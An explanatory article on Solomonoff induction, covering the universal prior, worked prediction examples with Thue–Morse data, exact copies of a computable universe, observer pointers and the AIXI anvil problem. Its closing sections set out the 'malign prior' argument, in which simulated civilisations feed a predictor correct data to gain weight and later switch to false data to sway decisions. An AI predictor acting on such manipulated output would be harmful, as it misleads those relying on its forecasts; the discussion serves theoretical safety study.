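# Solomonoff prediction with an exact copy of the universe: how an ideal predictor can compute the actual future if the universe is computable

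## Predicting a sequence by weighing every computer program

If some finite computer program could reproduce the whole history of the universe, including the future, a predictor that weighs every possible program would already be weighing that one. It could run the program ahead of events to predict what happens next.

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of ideal prediction. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American researcher trained in physics, developed it in the early 1960s as a general account of how to forecast from past observations. The Solomonoff predictor begins with all the programs that could produce its data, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and adjusts the weights as the data arrive. Nobody can build one because it needs unlimited computing power, but that power also lets it contain an exact copy of a computable universe. *Embedded World-Models* (2018),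 an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the general point that an agent bigger than its environment has room for an exact model of it.

### The task and the machine

Bits arrive one at a time. Before each one, the predictor gives a probability that it will be a 1. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) treats a predictor as just a function that takes the string seen so far and returns that probability.

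Most questions about the future can be posed as sequence prediction. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, held that almost all problems of induction, and perhaps all, amount to extrapolating one very long string of symbols. For example, to predict whether it will rain tomorrow, one can write the weather records in binary and predict how the string continues. Several streams of data can be interleaved into one string.

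Predicting a sequence is difficult because every finite string has endlessly many continuations, each supported by some rule. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, an online tutorial, uses the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7. If the rule is to list the odd numbers, the next number is 9, but the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) gives the same first four numbers and then 33. Almost anyone would bet on 9, usually because the first rule is simpler. Solomonoff used computers to define "rule" and "simpler" exactly.

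A rule is written as a *program*, a finite string of bits that a computer runs as instructions, such as an encoding of "print 01 over and over". The computer is a *universal machine*, a fixed machine that can run any program, like a laptop with unlimited memory. It is based on the abstract machines that Alan Turing described in 1936. In the version used for prediction, the machine reads its program from a one-way input tape, works on a second tape, and prints on a third, where it can add bits but can't erase or change them.

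A sequence is *computable* if some program can print it bit by bit without end, as programs can for the binary digits of π. A probability distribution over sequences is computable if some program can calculate the probability of any finite string. For a fair coin, for example, every string of t bits has probability 2^-t. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe a sequence with the digits of π in the even positions and random bits in the odd ones. Almost certainly no program can print that whole sequence, but a short one can give the correct probabilities at every position. Likewise, a universe is *computable* if some finite program can generate its whole history or the probabilities of its events.

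The *complexity* of a sequence or a distribution, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. The phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" fully describes the first string in about twenty-five characters, while the random digits have no complete description much shorter than themselves.

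K depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other, so a program for one will run on the other with a translator in front of it. By the *invariance theorem*, the two values of K therefore differ by no more than the length of a translator, whatever the sequence. But Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complicated, some universal machine makes K equal to 1. They therefore assume a "natural" machine, one without a built-in bias towards particular strings, and admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural. Sterkenburg adds that if you fix the sequence first and choose the machines afterwards, the gap between the two values can be as large as you like. So a statement like "the universe has a short program" has a definite meaning only for a specified machine.

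### Weights from coin flips

Tossing a fair coin for each input bit the universal machine reads gives it a random program. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^-L, which is one in eight for three bits and about one in a thousand for ten. These probabilities are the *universal prior*, the predictor's starting weights. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the coin tossing alone produces a preference for simple rules.

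Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same weights by a different route. They treat all strings of some large length N as equally likely programs. A program of L bits begins 2^(N−L) of those strings, and they all count as the same program because the machine never reads the padding that follows it. The program's share of the strings is 2^(N−L) divided by 2^N, or 2^-L, so shorter programs get more weight even though all the strings are equally likely.

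Write M(x) for the probability that the output of the randomly fed machine begins with the string x. It equals the combined weight of all the programs that print x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-L(p) over every program p whose output begins with x,

where L(p) is the length of p. To avoid double counting, the sum takes in only minimal programs, those that would fail to print x if they lost their last bit. The forecast is then a ratio:

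probability that the next bit is 1 = M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 means x followed by a 1. The denominator is the weight of everything that fits the data so far, and the numerator is the part of that weight whose next printed bit is a 1.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the data be 0101, and pretend that only three programs fit, although a real universal machine would have infinitely many:

| Program | Length | Weight, in units of 2^-13 | Next bit |
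|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates 0 and 1 forever | 10 bits | 8 | 0 |
| Prints 0101, then only 1s | 13 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Prints 0101, then runs on without printing | 13 bits | 1 | none |

The total is 10 units, so the forecast gives 80% to a 0 and 10% to a 1. If a 0 comes next, the second and third programs have failed, and the alternating program alone determines the forecast from then on.

Removing failed programs in this way is Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence. Bayes's rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the new observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. A program that prints a single definite sequence gave the observation a probability of either 1 or 0, so the multiplication either leaves its weight unchanged or reduces it permanently to zero.

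Hypotheses that involve chance fade more gradually. The same coin tosses can represent them because, as MIRI explains, the opening bits of the input can instruct the machine to use the rest of the tape as a source of randomness. Suppose the instruction "copy everything that follows to the output" takes c bits. Printing a given string of n bits then takes those c bits followed by the n bits themselves, so the program's weight is 2^-c times 2^-n. Each observed bit halves this weight, as Bayes's rule requires for a hypothesis that gave each bit a probability of one half. A program for a biased coin, or for a universe with random events, loses weight at a rate set by the probabilities it assigns to the observations.

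One can also define the mixture directly over probability distributions, giving each a weight of 2^-K. Rathmanner and Hutter report that this version and the coin-flip version agree up to a constant factor, because every random process is equivalent to some mixture of deterministic ones.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that the collection of programs is broad enough to include an exact copy of the reader, looking at the same string of bits and trying to guess the next one. That copy starts with a very low weight because specifying a person takes a great many bits.

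### The missing probability

In the toy case the two forecasts add up to 90%, and the missing 10% belongs to the program that stopped printing. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) traces the shortfall to such programs, which print part of a string and then calculate forever without adding to it. Their weight counts toward M(x) but toward neither M(x0) nor M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). A function with this property is called a *semimeasure*; for an ordinary probability measure, the sum would equal M(x). No one can remove these programs beforehand, because no general procedure can tell whether a running program will ever print again.

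Solomonoff fixed this by rescaling the two forecasts at each step so that they add up to one, which turns 80% and 10% into about 89% and 11%. Other writers have looked for a meaning in the lost probability, such as the chance that the universe ends. Sterkenburg is unconvinced, because if a binary string can encode anything, it could also encode the end of the universe. The semimeasure looks more like a technical compromise needed to have a universal mixture at all. The lost probability is fairly harmless for the exact copy, since that program never stops printing the universe's data.

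A more serious defect of M is that no program can compute it. Gács and Vitányi say this and conclude that the formula can serve only as an ideal to guide practical prediction. One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs side by side for longer and longer, adding 2^-L to a tally whenever a new program of length L prints x. The tally only rises and approaches the right value, but no one knows at any stage how far it still has to go. The forecast is harder to approximate because it is a ratio of two such tallies, so the running estimate can move up or down.

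### From Solomonoff's memo to Levin's machines

Solomonoff had attended the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's courses at Chicago, and wanted a theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's. Gács and Vitányi recount an exchange between Solomonoff and John McCarthy, one of the organisers, at the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference on artificial intelligence. McCarthy proposed that every mathematical problem comes down to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a given output. Solomonoff offered as a counterexample the problem of predicting how a sequence continues, given its start. The exchange ended with McCarthy wondering whether one wouldn't accept a machine's continuation as a reasonable extrapolation after seeing it produce the start.

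Solomonoff published a first version of the theory as a technical report in 1960 and followed it with a long two-part paper in 1964. The paper described four models of induction, one of which based its prior on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. Solomonoff warned in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. An early problem was that giving every string of n bits a weight of 2^-n makes the total infinite, because the weights for each length already add up to one. Solomonoff patched this with a damping factor.

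Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous in 1970–71 by using machines that read and print in one direction only. On such a machine, no minimal program for x extends another, so the programs' weights cannot add up to more than one and the damping factor is unnecessary. Solomonoff welcomed the new form except for the semimeasure, and argued at length with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay in favour of rescaling. Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin had each arrived at K independently, and it came to be named after Kolmogorov. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a convergence theorem, which the 1964 paper had lacked, showing that the forecasts approach the true probabilities whenever the source of the data is computable. Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give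 almost the same predictions, though nobody can compute it.

### Log loss and realizability

The usual measure of forecast error in this theory is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. If a predictor gives each of two outcomes a probability of one half, its loss is one bit whichever occurs. In the toy case, the predictor gives 0 a probability of 80% and 1 a probability of 10%, so its loss is about 0.32 bits if the 0 arrives and about 3.3 bits if the 1 arrives. A predictor that gives an outcome a probability of 100% has zero loss if that outcome occurs and infinite loss if it doesn't.

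A predictor's total log loss over a string is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole string. This is because that probability is the product of the probabilities it gave to each successive symbol, and logarithms turn products into sums. For the Solomonoff predictor, without the rescaling, the total is −log M(x). A predictor that gave the actual data a probability of one in a thousand has lost about ten bits, however the loss was divided among the symbols.

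*Realizability* is the assumption that the true source of the data is among the hypotheses with positive prior weight. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a "grain of truth". In most statistical work the assumption is doubtful, because the statistician has chosen a limited family of models that may not include the true source. The universal prior gives positive weight to every computable source, so here realizability depends only on whether the source is computable.

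Whether our universe is computable is disputed. Rathmanner and Hutter think it is, because physical laws are precise rules that a machine can follow if it is given random bits for quantum events. Sterkenburg calls this kind of stance hard to evaluate, and cites a quip by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature, as far as anyone knows, is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. No finite record could settle the question by itself, since for any finite string there is a program that prints it.

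If the universe is computable and deterministic, realizability holds in its strongest form. The collection then contains an *exact copy*, a program whose output matches the true data at every step, including future steps.

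## How a copy of the universe comes to control the forecasts

An exact copy starts out with almost no influence on the forecasts. If its program is one kilobyte long, or 8,192 bits, its starting weight is 2^-8192, which is about one part in 10^2466. A vast number of shorter programs start with more weight, and nearly all of them are wrong about the universe. But each wrong program eventually prints a wrong bit or stops printing, and its weight then drops to zero permanently, while the copy keeps all of its weight.

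### From a computable universe to a forecast

Suppose the universe is computable and deterministic, so that some finite program generates its whole history. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, goes further, adopting computer pioneer Konrad Zuse's idea that the universe is a running computation. The computer might be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to one fixed rule. Solomonoff prediction doesn't depend on this idea. It requires only a program with the right output, and that program exists as a string of bits whether or not anything in nature is running it.

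The predictor's mixture contains every program, so it contains this one. Programs are finite strings, and one could list them in order of length, starting with the shortest. Every program then has a place on the list and a positive weight. The weights have to be unequal for this to work. With infinitely many programs, an equal share for each would be zero, and no evidence could ever raise it, since updating only multiplies weights. (If the data are one observer's view of the universe and not its complete state, the program also needs a pointer to say which bits to print.)

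The predictor then begins to discard programs that conflict with the data. Some programs always remain, because for every finite string there is a program that prints it. A single hypothesis that gave zero probability to what then happened cannot make further predictions. In a phrase that Sterkenburg borrows from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, it would "go into a coma". The mixture can drop such a hypothesis and predict with those that remain.

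Removing programs raises the share of those that are left. If the copy's program has L bits, its weight is always 2^-L, and the total weight of everything that fits the data x is M(x). So

copy's share of the weight = 2^-L / M(x).

As x gets longer, programs drop out of the total and never return, so M(x) never increases and the copy's share of it never decreases. The share may stay the same for a long time if all the remaining programs keep printing the same bits.

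To compute the future, the predictor only has to keep running the copy. The copy has already printed all the data so far, since otherwise the predictor would have eliminated it. Each further bit it prints will be the next bit of the data.

### A worked example with four programs

Suppose the "universe" emits the bits 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, the start of the Thue–Morse sequence. A simple rule generates this sequence: start with 0, then repeatedly append a copy of everything so far with each bit flipped. This gives 0, 01, 0110, 01101001, and so on. The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, so any program that repeats a fixed pattern eventually gets a bit wrong.

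Suppose the mixture contains just four programs. Their lengths are invented for this example, since the real lengths would depend on the universal machine.

| Program | Length | Relative weight | First eight bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 5 bits | 128 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Repeat 011 | 6 bits | 64 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 |
| Thue–Morse rule | 9 bits | 8 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 |
| 01101, then zeros | 12 bits | 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 |

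Each extra bit of length halves a rule's weight, so the Thue–Morse rule, which is four bits longer than "repeat 01", has 1/16 the weight. The four weights add up to 201, and the exact copy has a starting weight of 8, or about 4% of the total.

| Step | True bit | Probability given to it | Log loss in bits | Program removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 73/201, about 36% | 1.46 | Repeat 01 |
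| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 6 | 0 | 9/73, about 12% | 3.02 | Repeat 011 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 8 | 1 | 8/9, about 89% | 0.17 | 01101, then zeros |

All four programs print 0 and then 1, so the first two forecasts are certain and correct, and they leave the weights unchanged. The programs' outputs first differ at step 3. "Repeat 01" prints a 0 and has 128 of the 201 units of weight, so the predictor gives a 0 a probability of 64%. The actual bit is a 1, which eliminates "Repeat 01", the program with the largest weight. The other three programs keep their combined 73 units.

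The worst forecast comes at step 6, after five bits of data. The failure of "repeat 01" had raised the shares of all the remaining programs, right and wrong, by the same factor, 201/73. The false rule "repeat 011" went from 32% of the weight to 88%, while the true rule went from 4% to 11%. So the predictor gave a 1 a probability of 88% and was wrong again. The copy's share can only rise, but for a while a wrong program's share can rise by more percentage points.

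Only two programs remain at step 7, and both print a 0. At step 8 the Thue–Morse rule, which has 8 of the 9 remaining units of weight, correctly prints a 1. This eliminates the other program and leaves the Thue–Morse rule with all the weight.

The total loss is easiest to see by multiplying the probabilities at the three uncertain steps:

73/201 × 9/73 × 8/9 = 8/201.

The 73s and the 9s cancel because the weight that survives one disagreement is the total weight at the next, so only the copy's starting share, 8/201, remains. The total log loss is therefore log2(201/8), or about 4.65 bits, regardless of the order in which the rivals fail. If the universe had followed "repeat 01" instead, the total loss would be 0.65 bits, and if it had followed "01101, then zeros", 7.65 bits. The loss is larger when the universe's program is longer, and in the full mixture the general bound on the loss also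 grows with the length of that program.

A forecaster who always named the more likely bit would have made two mistakes, at steps 3 and 6. Schmidhuber remarks that when the source of the data is deterministic, a predictor that uses the mixture soon stops making errors. It can stop naming the wrong bit well before it becomes certain. At step 8, for example, the more likely bit was correct but had a probability of only 89%.

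### The millionth bit

Once the Thue–Morse rule is the only program left, the predictor can compute later bits before they arrive. To get the millionth bit, it can run the program until it has printed a million bits and read the last one. This sequence also has a shortcut. The bit at position n is 0 if n − 1 has an even number of 1s in binary, and 1 if it has an odd number. In binary 999,999 is 11110100001000111111, which has twelve 1s, so the millionth bit is 0.

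"Repeat 011" and "01101, then zeros" also happen to have a 0 as their millionth bit. The toy predictor therefore predicted that bit with certainty from step 3 onwards, when its forecast of the sixth bit was still badly wrong. Forecasts of distant bits depend on which surviving programs agree about them, so the predictor can sometimes get those bits right before it has found the true rule.

The predictor can also forecast several bits together. As with a single bit, the probability that the data x continue with the string y is M(xy)/M(x). After five bits of the example, the predictor gives 88% to the continuation 101, 11% to the true continuation 001, and about 1% to 000. Each figure is the share held by the program that prints that continuation.

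There may be no shortcut like counting 1s for a whole universe. The copy would then have to compute every state between the beginning and the event being predicted, which might take far more steps than the universe itself takes. This doesn't affect the Solomonoff predictor's forecasts, because the theory doesn't penalize long running times and assumes that any finite calculation finishes before the next bit arrives.

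### Computing the future without receiving it

This can look like cheating. A character in Yudkowsky's introductory dialogue on Solomonoff induction calls it "the most ridiculously cheating cheat in the history of cheating".

The copy is in the mixture because every program is, including programs for every other computable future. Nobody who knew the future put it there. The predictor is like a pupil who brings every possible answer sheet to an exam, hears the correct answer after each question, and throws away the sheets that got it wrong. Late in the exam, nearly every sheet with much weight agrees with the examiner's, so late in the example the forecasts come straight from a program that prints all the answers.

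Soares (2015) notes in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that if predictors were scored on only one environment, the best one would have that environment hard-coded, and this "would hardly be a problem of learning". The Solomonoff predictor also includes a program that computes the actual future, but it includes programs for all the wrong futures as well, and it weights all these programs using only the past data and their lengths.

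Comparing two universes that agree up to now shows that the predictor receives no information from the future. Suppose one follows the Thue–Morse rule and the other follows "01101, then zeros". Both emit 0110100 in their first seven steps. The predictor's forecast depends only on the string so far, so in both universes it gives probability 8/9 to a 1 and 1/9 to a 0. This forecast is good in the Thue–Morse universe, where the next bit is a 1, but poor in the other, where it is a 0. A predictor that received just the next bit from the future would get both right.

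The forecasts come true because the copy and the universe start from the same state and follow the same rule, so they produce the same events. The copy produces them sooner only because its computing time isn't counted. Astronomers do this on a small scale. They already know that the Moon's shadow will cross Luxor, in Egypt, during the solar eclipse of 2 August 2027, because they have equations for the motions of the Sun, Earth and Moon and can compute those motions faster than they happen. An exact copy does the same for every event, with no approximation.

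### An agent with room for the whole world

Soares writes that Solomonoff's approach solves the prediction problem "by simply being larger than the environment", since one of the machines in its distribution is, by assumption, the real environment. Soares is arguing that this solution fails for a predictor inside the universe, but the description is fair for a predictor outside it.

"Larger" here refers to working memory, not the length of the program. One of Yudkowsky's characters guesses that the laws of physics would fit into a few kilobytes, but running such a program takes enough memory to keep track of everything in the simulated universe. The predictor also has to run all the other programs, many of which describe universes bigger than ours.

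*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the advantage of an agent larger than its environment with Alexei, a character who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. An exact model of the game he is playing would be enough to predict it, but Alexei may not know which game that is, so he has to hold every possible game in his head and find out which one is his. For any particular game, he already knows what each button press would do.

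Yudkowsky also uses "exact copy" to refer to copies of people, namely the reader, as mentioned earlier, and the mathematician Terence Tao, in the dialogue. A copy of a person gives a weaker guarantee than a copy of the universe. If a copy of Tao is one of the programs, the predictor will in the long run do about as well as Tao or better, but Tao could be wrong about the next bit. The copy of the universe is never wrong, so a predictor that does about as well in the long run will be right too.

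The two cases are formally alike. A character in the dialogue says there is no sharp line between rules for predicting the world and rules for how the world behaves. In Sterkenburg's terms, a program for a deterministic universe is a probability distribution that puts all its probability on a single sequence. A forecaster using that distribution would give 100% to the right bit every time.

### Rivals that diverge later

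The search ends at step 8 in the four-program example but never ends in the full mixture. For any step number n, some program follows the Thue–Morse rule up to step n and then prints the opposite of what the rule requires. After a thousand bits, infinitely many of these programs still match the data because they switch later.

The data don't favor the true rule over a rival that has matched it so far. After seven bits of the example, the Thue–Morse rule and "01101, then zeros" had both predicted every bit correctly. The odds were 8 to 1 in favor of the Thue–Morse rule only because its program was three bits shorter.

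Theories in physics also have rivals like these. Schmidhuber notes that the theory of gravitation predicts apples will fall on planets in other galaxies, which nobody can currently check. A theory with separate laws for apples on other planets fits the same observations. People believe the single law because it is simpler, and the universal prior quantifies that preference.

A rival program that follows a rule up to some step and then switches has to specify that step. A typical number near a million takes about 20 bits to write down, so a rival that switches there has roughly a millionth of the rule's weight. But some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. Suppose a program that follows the rule until step 10^100 and then reverses it is only 30 bits longer than the rule itself. It then has about a billionth of the rule's weight, and nobody could collect enough data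 in the lifetime of the stars to rule it out.

The exact copies nevertheless end up with almost all the weight. Many programs print the same sequence. One Thue–Morse program might append opposites, another might count 1s, and infinitely many more might do either of these along with some useless extra work. They all print the same bits, so their weights add up to a combined weight W. Every other program fails at some definite step. Infinitely many rivals remain at every stage, but the combined weight of all programs is finite, so the weight of the remaining rivals shrinks towards zero as the data x grow longer. M(x) therefore falls towards W, but never below it, and the exact copies' share, W/M(x), approaches 1. The probability given to the correct next bit then also approaches 1, which is what Sterkenburg means by saying that a predictor converges on a sequence.

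The predictor gives the true future at least the exact copies' share of the weight, W/M(x), as its probability over any stretch of time, because all the exact copies print that future. If their share is 99%, the predictor gives at least 99% probability to the correct next bit, and also to the complete, correct record of the next million years. Weather forecasts get worse the further ahead they go because small errors in the starting conditions grow. An exact copy has no such errors, so the remaining uncertainty comes from other programs that the data haven't yet ruled out. The predictor can't determine the exact copies' share from any finite record, though, because a program that first goes wrong at step 10^100 prints the same output as an exact copy until then.

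## Picking out one observer's data from a simulated universe

A program that computes the whole universe doesn't by itself predict anyone's observations. If the predictor's data come from a camera in Oslo, a simulation that prints the state of every particle since the Big Bang prints the wrong string, and the predictor will eliminate it within the first few bits. The exact copy is a longer program that runs the same simulation but prints only the camera's data. The part of the program that selects those bits is called the pointer.

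### What an address costs

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that anyone comparing theories of the universe should count the pointer as part of the theory. The total to keep small is

length of the laws + length of the initial conditions + length of the pointer.

One program generates a universe, and a second program reads that universe and prints one observer's data. The second program has to specify where the observer is and how its senses work. For a camera, that includes which way the lens faces and how the camera turns light into bits.

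Hutter guesses that ten pages of code, or about 20,000 bytes, could simulate the standard model of particle physics together with gravity. The shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. For the pointer, suppose as an illustration that the universe has 2^800 possible places and times. Each bit of an address halves the number of candidates, so specifying an arbitrary location takes about 800 bits. For comparison, the observable universe and its history contain about 2^817 cells one Planck length wide and one Planck time long, the smallest scales physicists normally discuss. An 800-bit pointer is much shorter than 16,000 bits of physics, but it still cuts the program's starting weight by a factor of about 10^241.

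If we ignored the length of pointers, we would prefer some absurd theories. One of Hutter's examples is the string made by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A very short program prints it, and it contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe up to any date. But the pointer to that record is about as long as the record itself. Hutter likens this to having a perfect map without knowing where you are on it.

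| Universe | Its program | Pointer to our data |
|---|---|---|
| Ours alone | Thousands of bits | Perhaps hundreds of bits |
| Every computable universe, run side by side | Short | Our universe's program plus our pointer within it |
| Every binary number in order | Very short | About as long as the data |

The middle row is a milder case. Running every program is easy to describe, and the result contains our universe if ours is computable. The pointer must then specify which universe is ours, which takes as many bits as describing our universe directly. The total description is therefore slightly longer than a description of our universe alone.

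### Cheap and expensive locations

A pointer can pick out an observer by numbering objects instead of giving coordinates. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so numbering them in order of formation takes about 75 bits. Another 3 bits pick out Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one person among seven billion. That makes 111 bits instead of 800. This total is too low, because a program that works with particles also needs definitions of "star", "planet" and "person", and Hutter doesn't count the bits for those. But the length of the definitions doesn't depend on the number of stars, so a bigger universe adds surprisingly few bits to the pointer.

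There are fewer than 2^112 strings of 111 bits or less, so at most that many of the 2^800 locations can have such a short address. Nearly all the rest need close to the full 800 bits. The exceptions have something distinctive about them, like being the first cell to contain matter or a moment with a round number. An observer close to such a landmark also has a short address.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, quotes a friend who weights every moment of experience by how easy it is to describe. The friend remarked that making the hottest object in the known universe must have greatly benefited our souls. Matolcsi finds this weighting "very wacky", but concedes that an infinite universe needs some weighting, and has no better one to offer. In forecasting, if the data so far fit two observers equally well, the predictor gives more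 weight to the one near the landmark.

### Two sleepers with the same memories

Suppose a laboratory scans a sleeping volunteer and builds an exact duplicate. In the morning, the original wakes in a red room and the duplicate in a blue one. The predictor has been receiving the signals in the volunteer's optic nerve for years, and now it has to predict the color.

The predictor may already have the physics exactly right, with both rooms and both sleepers in its simulation. But two programs still fit the data. They have the same laws and initial conditions, and differ only in whether their pointer leads to the original or the duplicate. They print the same bits until a sleeper's eyes open. If the pointers are equally long, the forecast is 50% red and 50% blue. This is *indexical uncertainty*, uncertainty about which observer in the world one is, and it can remain after every question about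 the world itself has an answer. Here it adds one bit of log loss. Seeing the wall eliminates one of the two programs, and the forecasts are certain again.

The pointers probably won't be equally long, because each one is a rule that has to work both before and after the copying. "Follow this lump of matter" leads to the original. "Follow the most recently built brain with these memories" leads to the duplicate and looks longer. If it is three bits longer, the predictor gives red a probability of 8/9. If each sleeper has a predictor, both make this forecast because they have identical data. The original's predictor loses 0.17 bits and the duplicate's loses 3.17, an average of 1.67, which is worse than the one bit each would have lost at even odds. The extra confidence came from the wording of the shortest rules and had nothing to do with how many people were about to see each color. A large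 arrow pointing at the duplicate's bed would make the duplicate easier to describe and shift the forecast towards blue.

The number of duplicates can also have little effect on the forecast. Suppose the original is in a red room and a thousand duplicates are in blue rooms. If a pointer uses one bit to distinguish the original from the duplicates, it needs about ten more bits to pick out a particular duplicate. Each duplicate therefore has about a thousandth of the original's weight. Together the duplicates have about as much weight as the original, so the forecast is still close to even between red and blue.

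Copying that happens every night is harder on the predictor. Following one line of descendants then takes a new bit of pointer each night, and for most lines no finite pointer is enough, so their data have no exact copy even though the universe as a whole has one. (In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, splits like this happen all the time.)

### A data stream outside physics

Some critics think the predictor has a more basic problem than an occasional lost bit. They call it *Cartesian*, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Every hypothesis it considers connects to its experience by the same rule: the nth bit the program prints is the nth bit the predictor receives. The critics object that this leaves no room for hypotheses about how the predictor's own computations depend on a physical machine, which other objects can damage or improve.

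Their best-known example concerns AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses a version of the Solomonoff predictor to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. If AIXI controlled a robot and designed its own experiments, it may drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. It has no hypothesis in which its experience ends, because the programs it uses as hypotheses print forever. The critics say that allowing programs that halt wouldn't help much. The instruction to halt takes extra bits that nothing in the past data supports, so a program that keeps printing will always be shorter. A program that switches to a blank signal after the anvil falls would likewise get less weight than one that switches to garbage.

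A specialist in AIXI replied that an end to the data is in practice the same as a constant signal, such as a black picture, which many programs output. Damage to a sensor is a computable change in the data, so some environment in the mixture already includes it. Like any learner that has never encountered the danger, AIXI may fail to predict what an anvil will do before one falls on it. The specialist granted that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but doubted that people can fully understand theirs.

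On forecasting, the reply is mostly right, and the pointer shows why. If the pointer selects the voltage on the camera's output wire, the simulated anvil crushes the simulated wire and the program prints a dead signal from then on. This takes no extra bits, because the laws of physics already cover anvils. But a different pointer might select the light arriving at the place where the camera stands. The two pointers agree for as long as the camera works, so an undamaged history can't tell them apart, and the predictor has only their lengths to go on. Watching other cameras get crushed doesn't help, since both programs predict that equally well. This is the part of the critics' complaint that survives. It matters more to an agent deciding whether to drop the anvil than to a pure forecaster, whose forecasts nobody can score once the data have stopped. (That no program in the mixture can contain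 the predictor itself is a separate difficulty for an embedded predictor.)

### A rival universe with a cheaper pointer

The program that simulates the true universe also needs a pointer to the observer's data, which makes the program longer. A shorter program that produces the same data would outweigh it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has argued that such programs probably exist and that their output would be untrustworthy. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in full.

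Xu begins with an imaginary programming language in which you have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The language also has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code, so the shortest way to write almost any long program is to put a normal program in quotes and run it. Similarly, the shortest program that outputs our camera's data might work by simulating a different universe.

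The argument assumes that very short programs generate lawful universes and that, because running time isn't penalized, some run long enough for intelligent life to evolve and spread. Xu estimates that a program for Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton with very simple rules, would take about 16 bytes, including a starting pattern that leads to life and a rule for reading out one cell, and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. The argument also assumes that the inhabitants eventually work out their own physics and realize that short programs read data from their universe, and that someone elsewhere may be using a Solomonoff predictor to make an important decision that they could gain from influencing. So they simulate other universes, find the data that such a predictor would be receiving, and write those data in a place that is easy to describe. A program that simulates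 their universe and reads that place now prints our camera's data. Its correct predictions increase its weight relative to other programs until the inhabitants choose to write false data.

A rival program that starts predicting wrongly at a later date normally needs extra bits to specify that date. Xu points out that these programs don't need them, because the inhabitants of the simulated universe decide when to change the output.

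The inhabitants seem to face the same costs as the true copy, since they have to find our universe and our camera among all the others. Their possible advantage is that they can ignore most of what exists. Nobody gains influence by forecasting the inside of a star, or a camera that no one is using for a decision. Suppose the true copy of our data costs T bits. Suppose also that the true copies of all the data streams that predictors use for important decisions have a combined weight of 2^-a. If the inhabitants choose only among those streams, in proportion to weight, ours comes up with probability 2^-(T−a), which amounts to T − a bits. Let R be the cost in bits of everything else: their universe, their decision to do this, and the place where they write. Then

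cost of the rival program = R + T − a,

and the rival outweighs the true copy if R is less than a. T cancels out of the comparison, so it makes no difference how complicated our own physics is. If R is 200 and a is 300, the rival has 2^100 times the weight of the true copy. With the numbers the other way round, the true copy leads by the same factor.

Nobody knows the value of R or a. Xu's 16 bytes would contribute 128 bits to R. For a, Xu guesses that the inhabitants would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, those whose universal machine makes the inhabitants' own universe simple, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to bother with. Those two guesses contribute only 30 to 40 bits to a. The largest saving should come from ignoring all the places that contain no predictor, but Xu doesn't estimate it separately. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing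 my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, makes much the same comparison, asking whether the rival universe's physics is more complicated than a pointer to our particular predictor, but isn't sure of the answer.

Wyeth also quotes a version by Wei Dai, in which the rival civilization runs a trillion simulations of us and each has about the same weight as the real thing. The duplicated sleepers example is a reason for caution about those weights. Picking out one of a trillion simulations in the same universe takes about 40 extra bits, so together they may have little more weight than a single simulation would.

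### Whether the inhabitants could find the right place

The most questionable premise is that the inhabitants can write where the program reads. Cohen disputes it in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The machine that runs a simulated universe prints its output on a separate tape, and nothing on that tape affects the simulation. The inhabitants could therefore know their own physics perfectly and still have no evidence about which events in their world cause a bit to appear on the tape. In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 10^38, which the inhabitants cannot narrow down however intelligent they are. A conspicuous place in their universe is no more likely than any other to be the one that determines the output.

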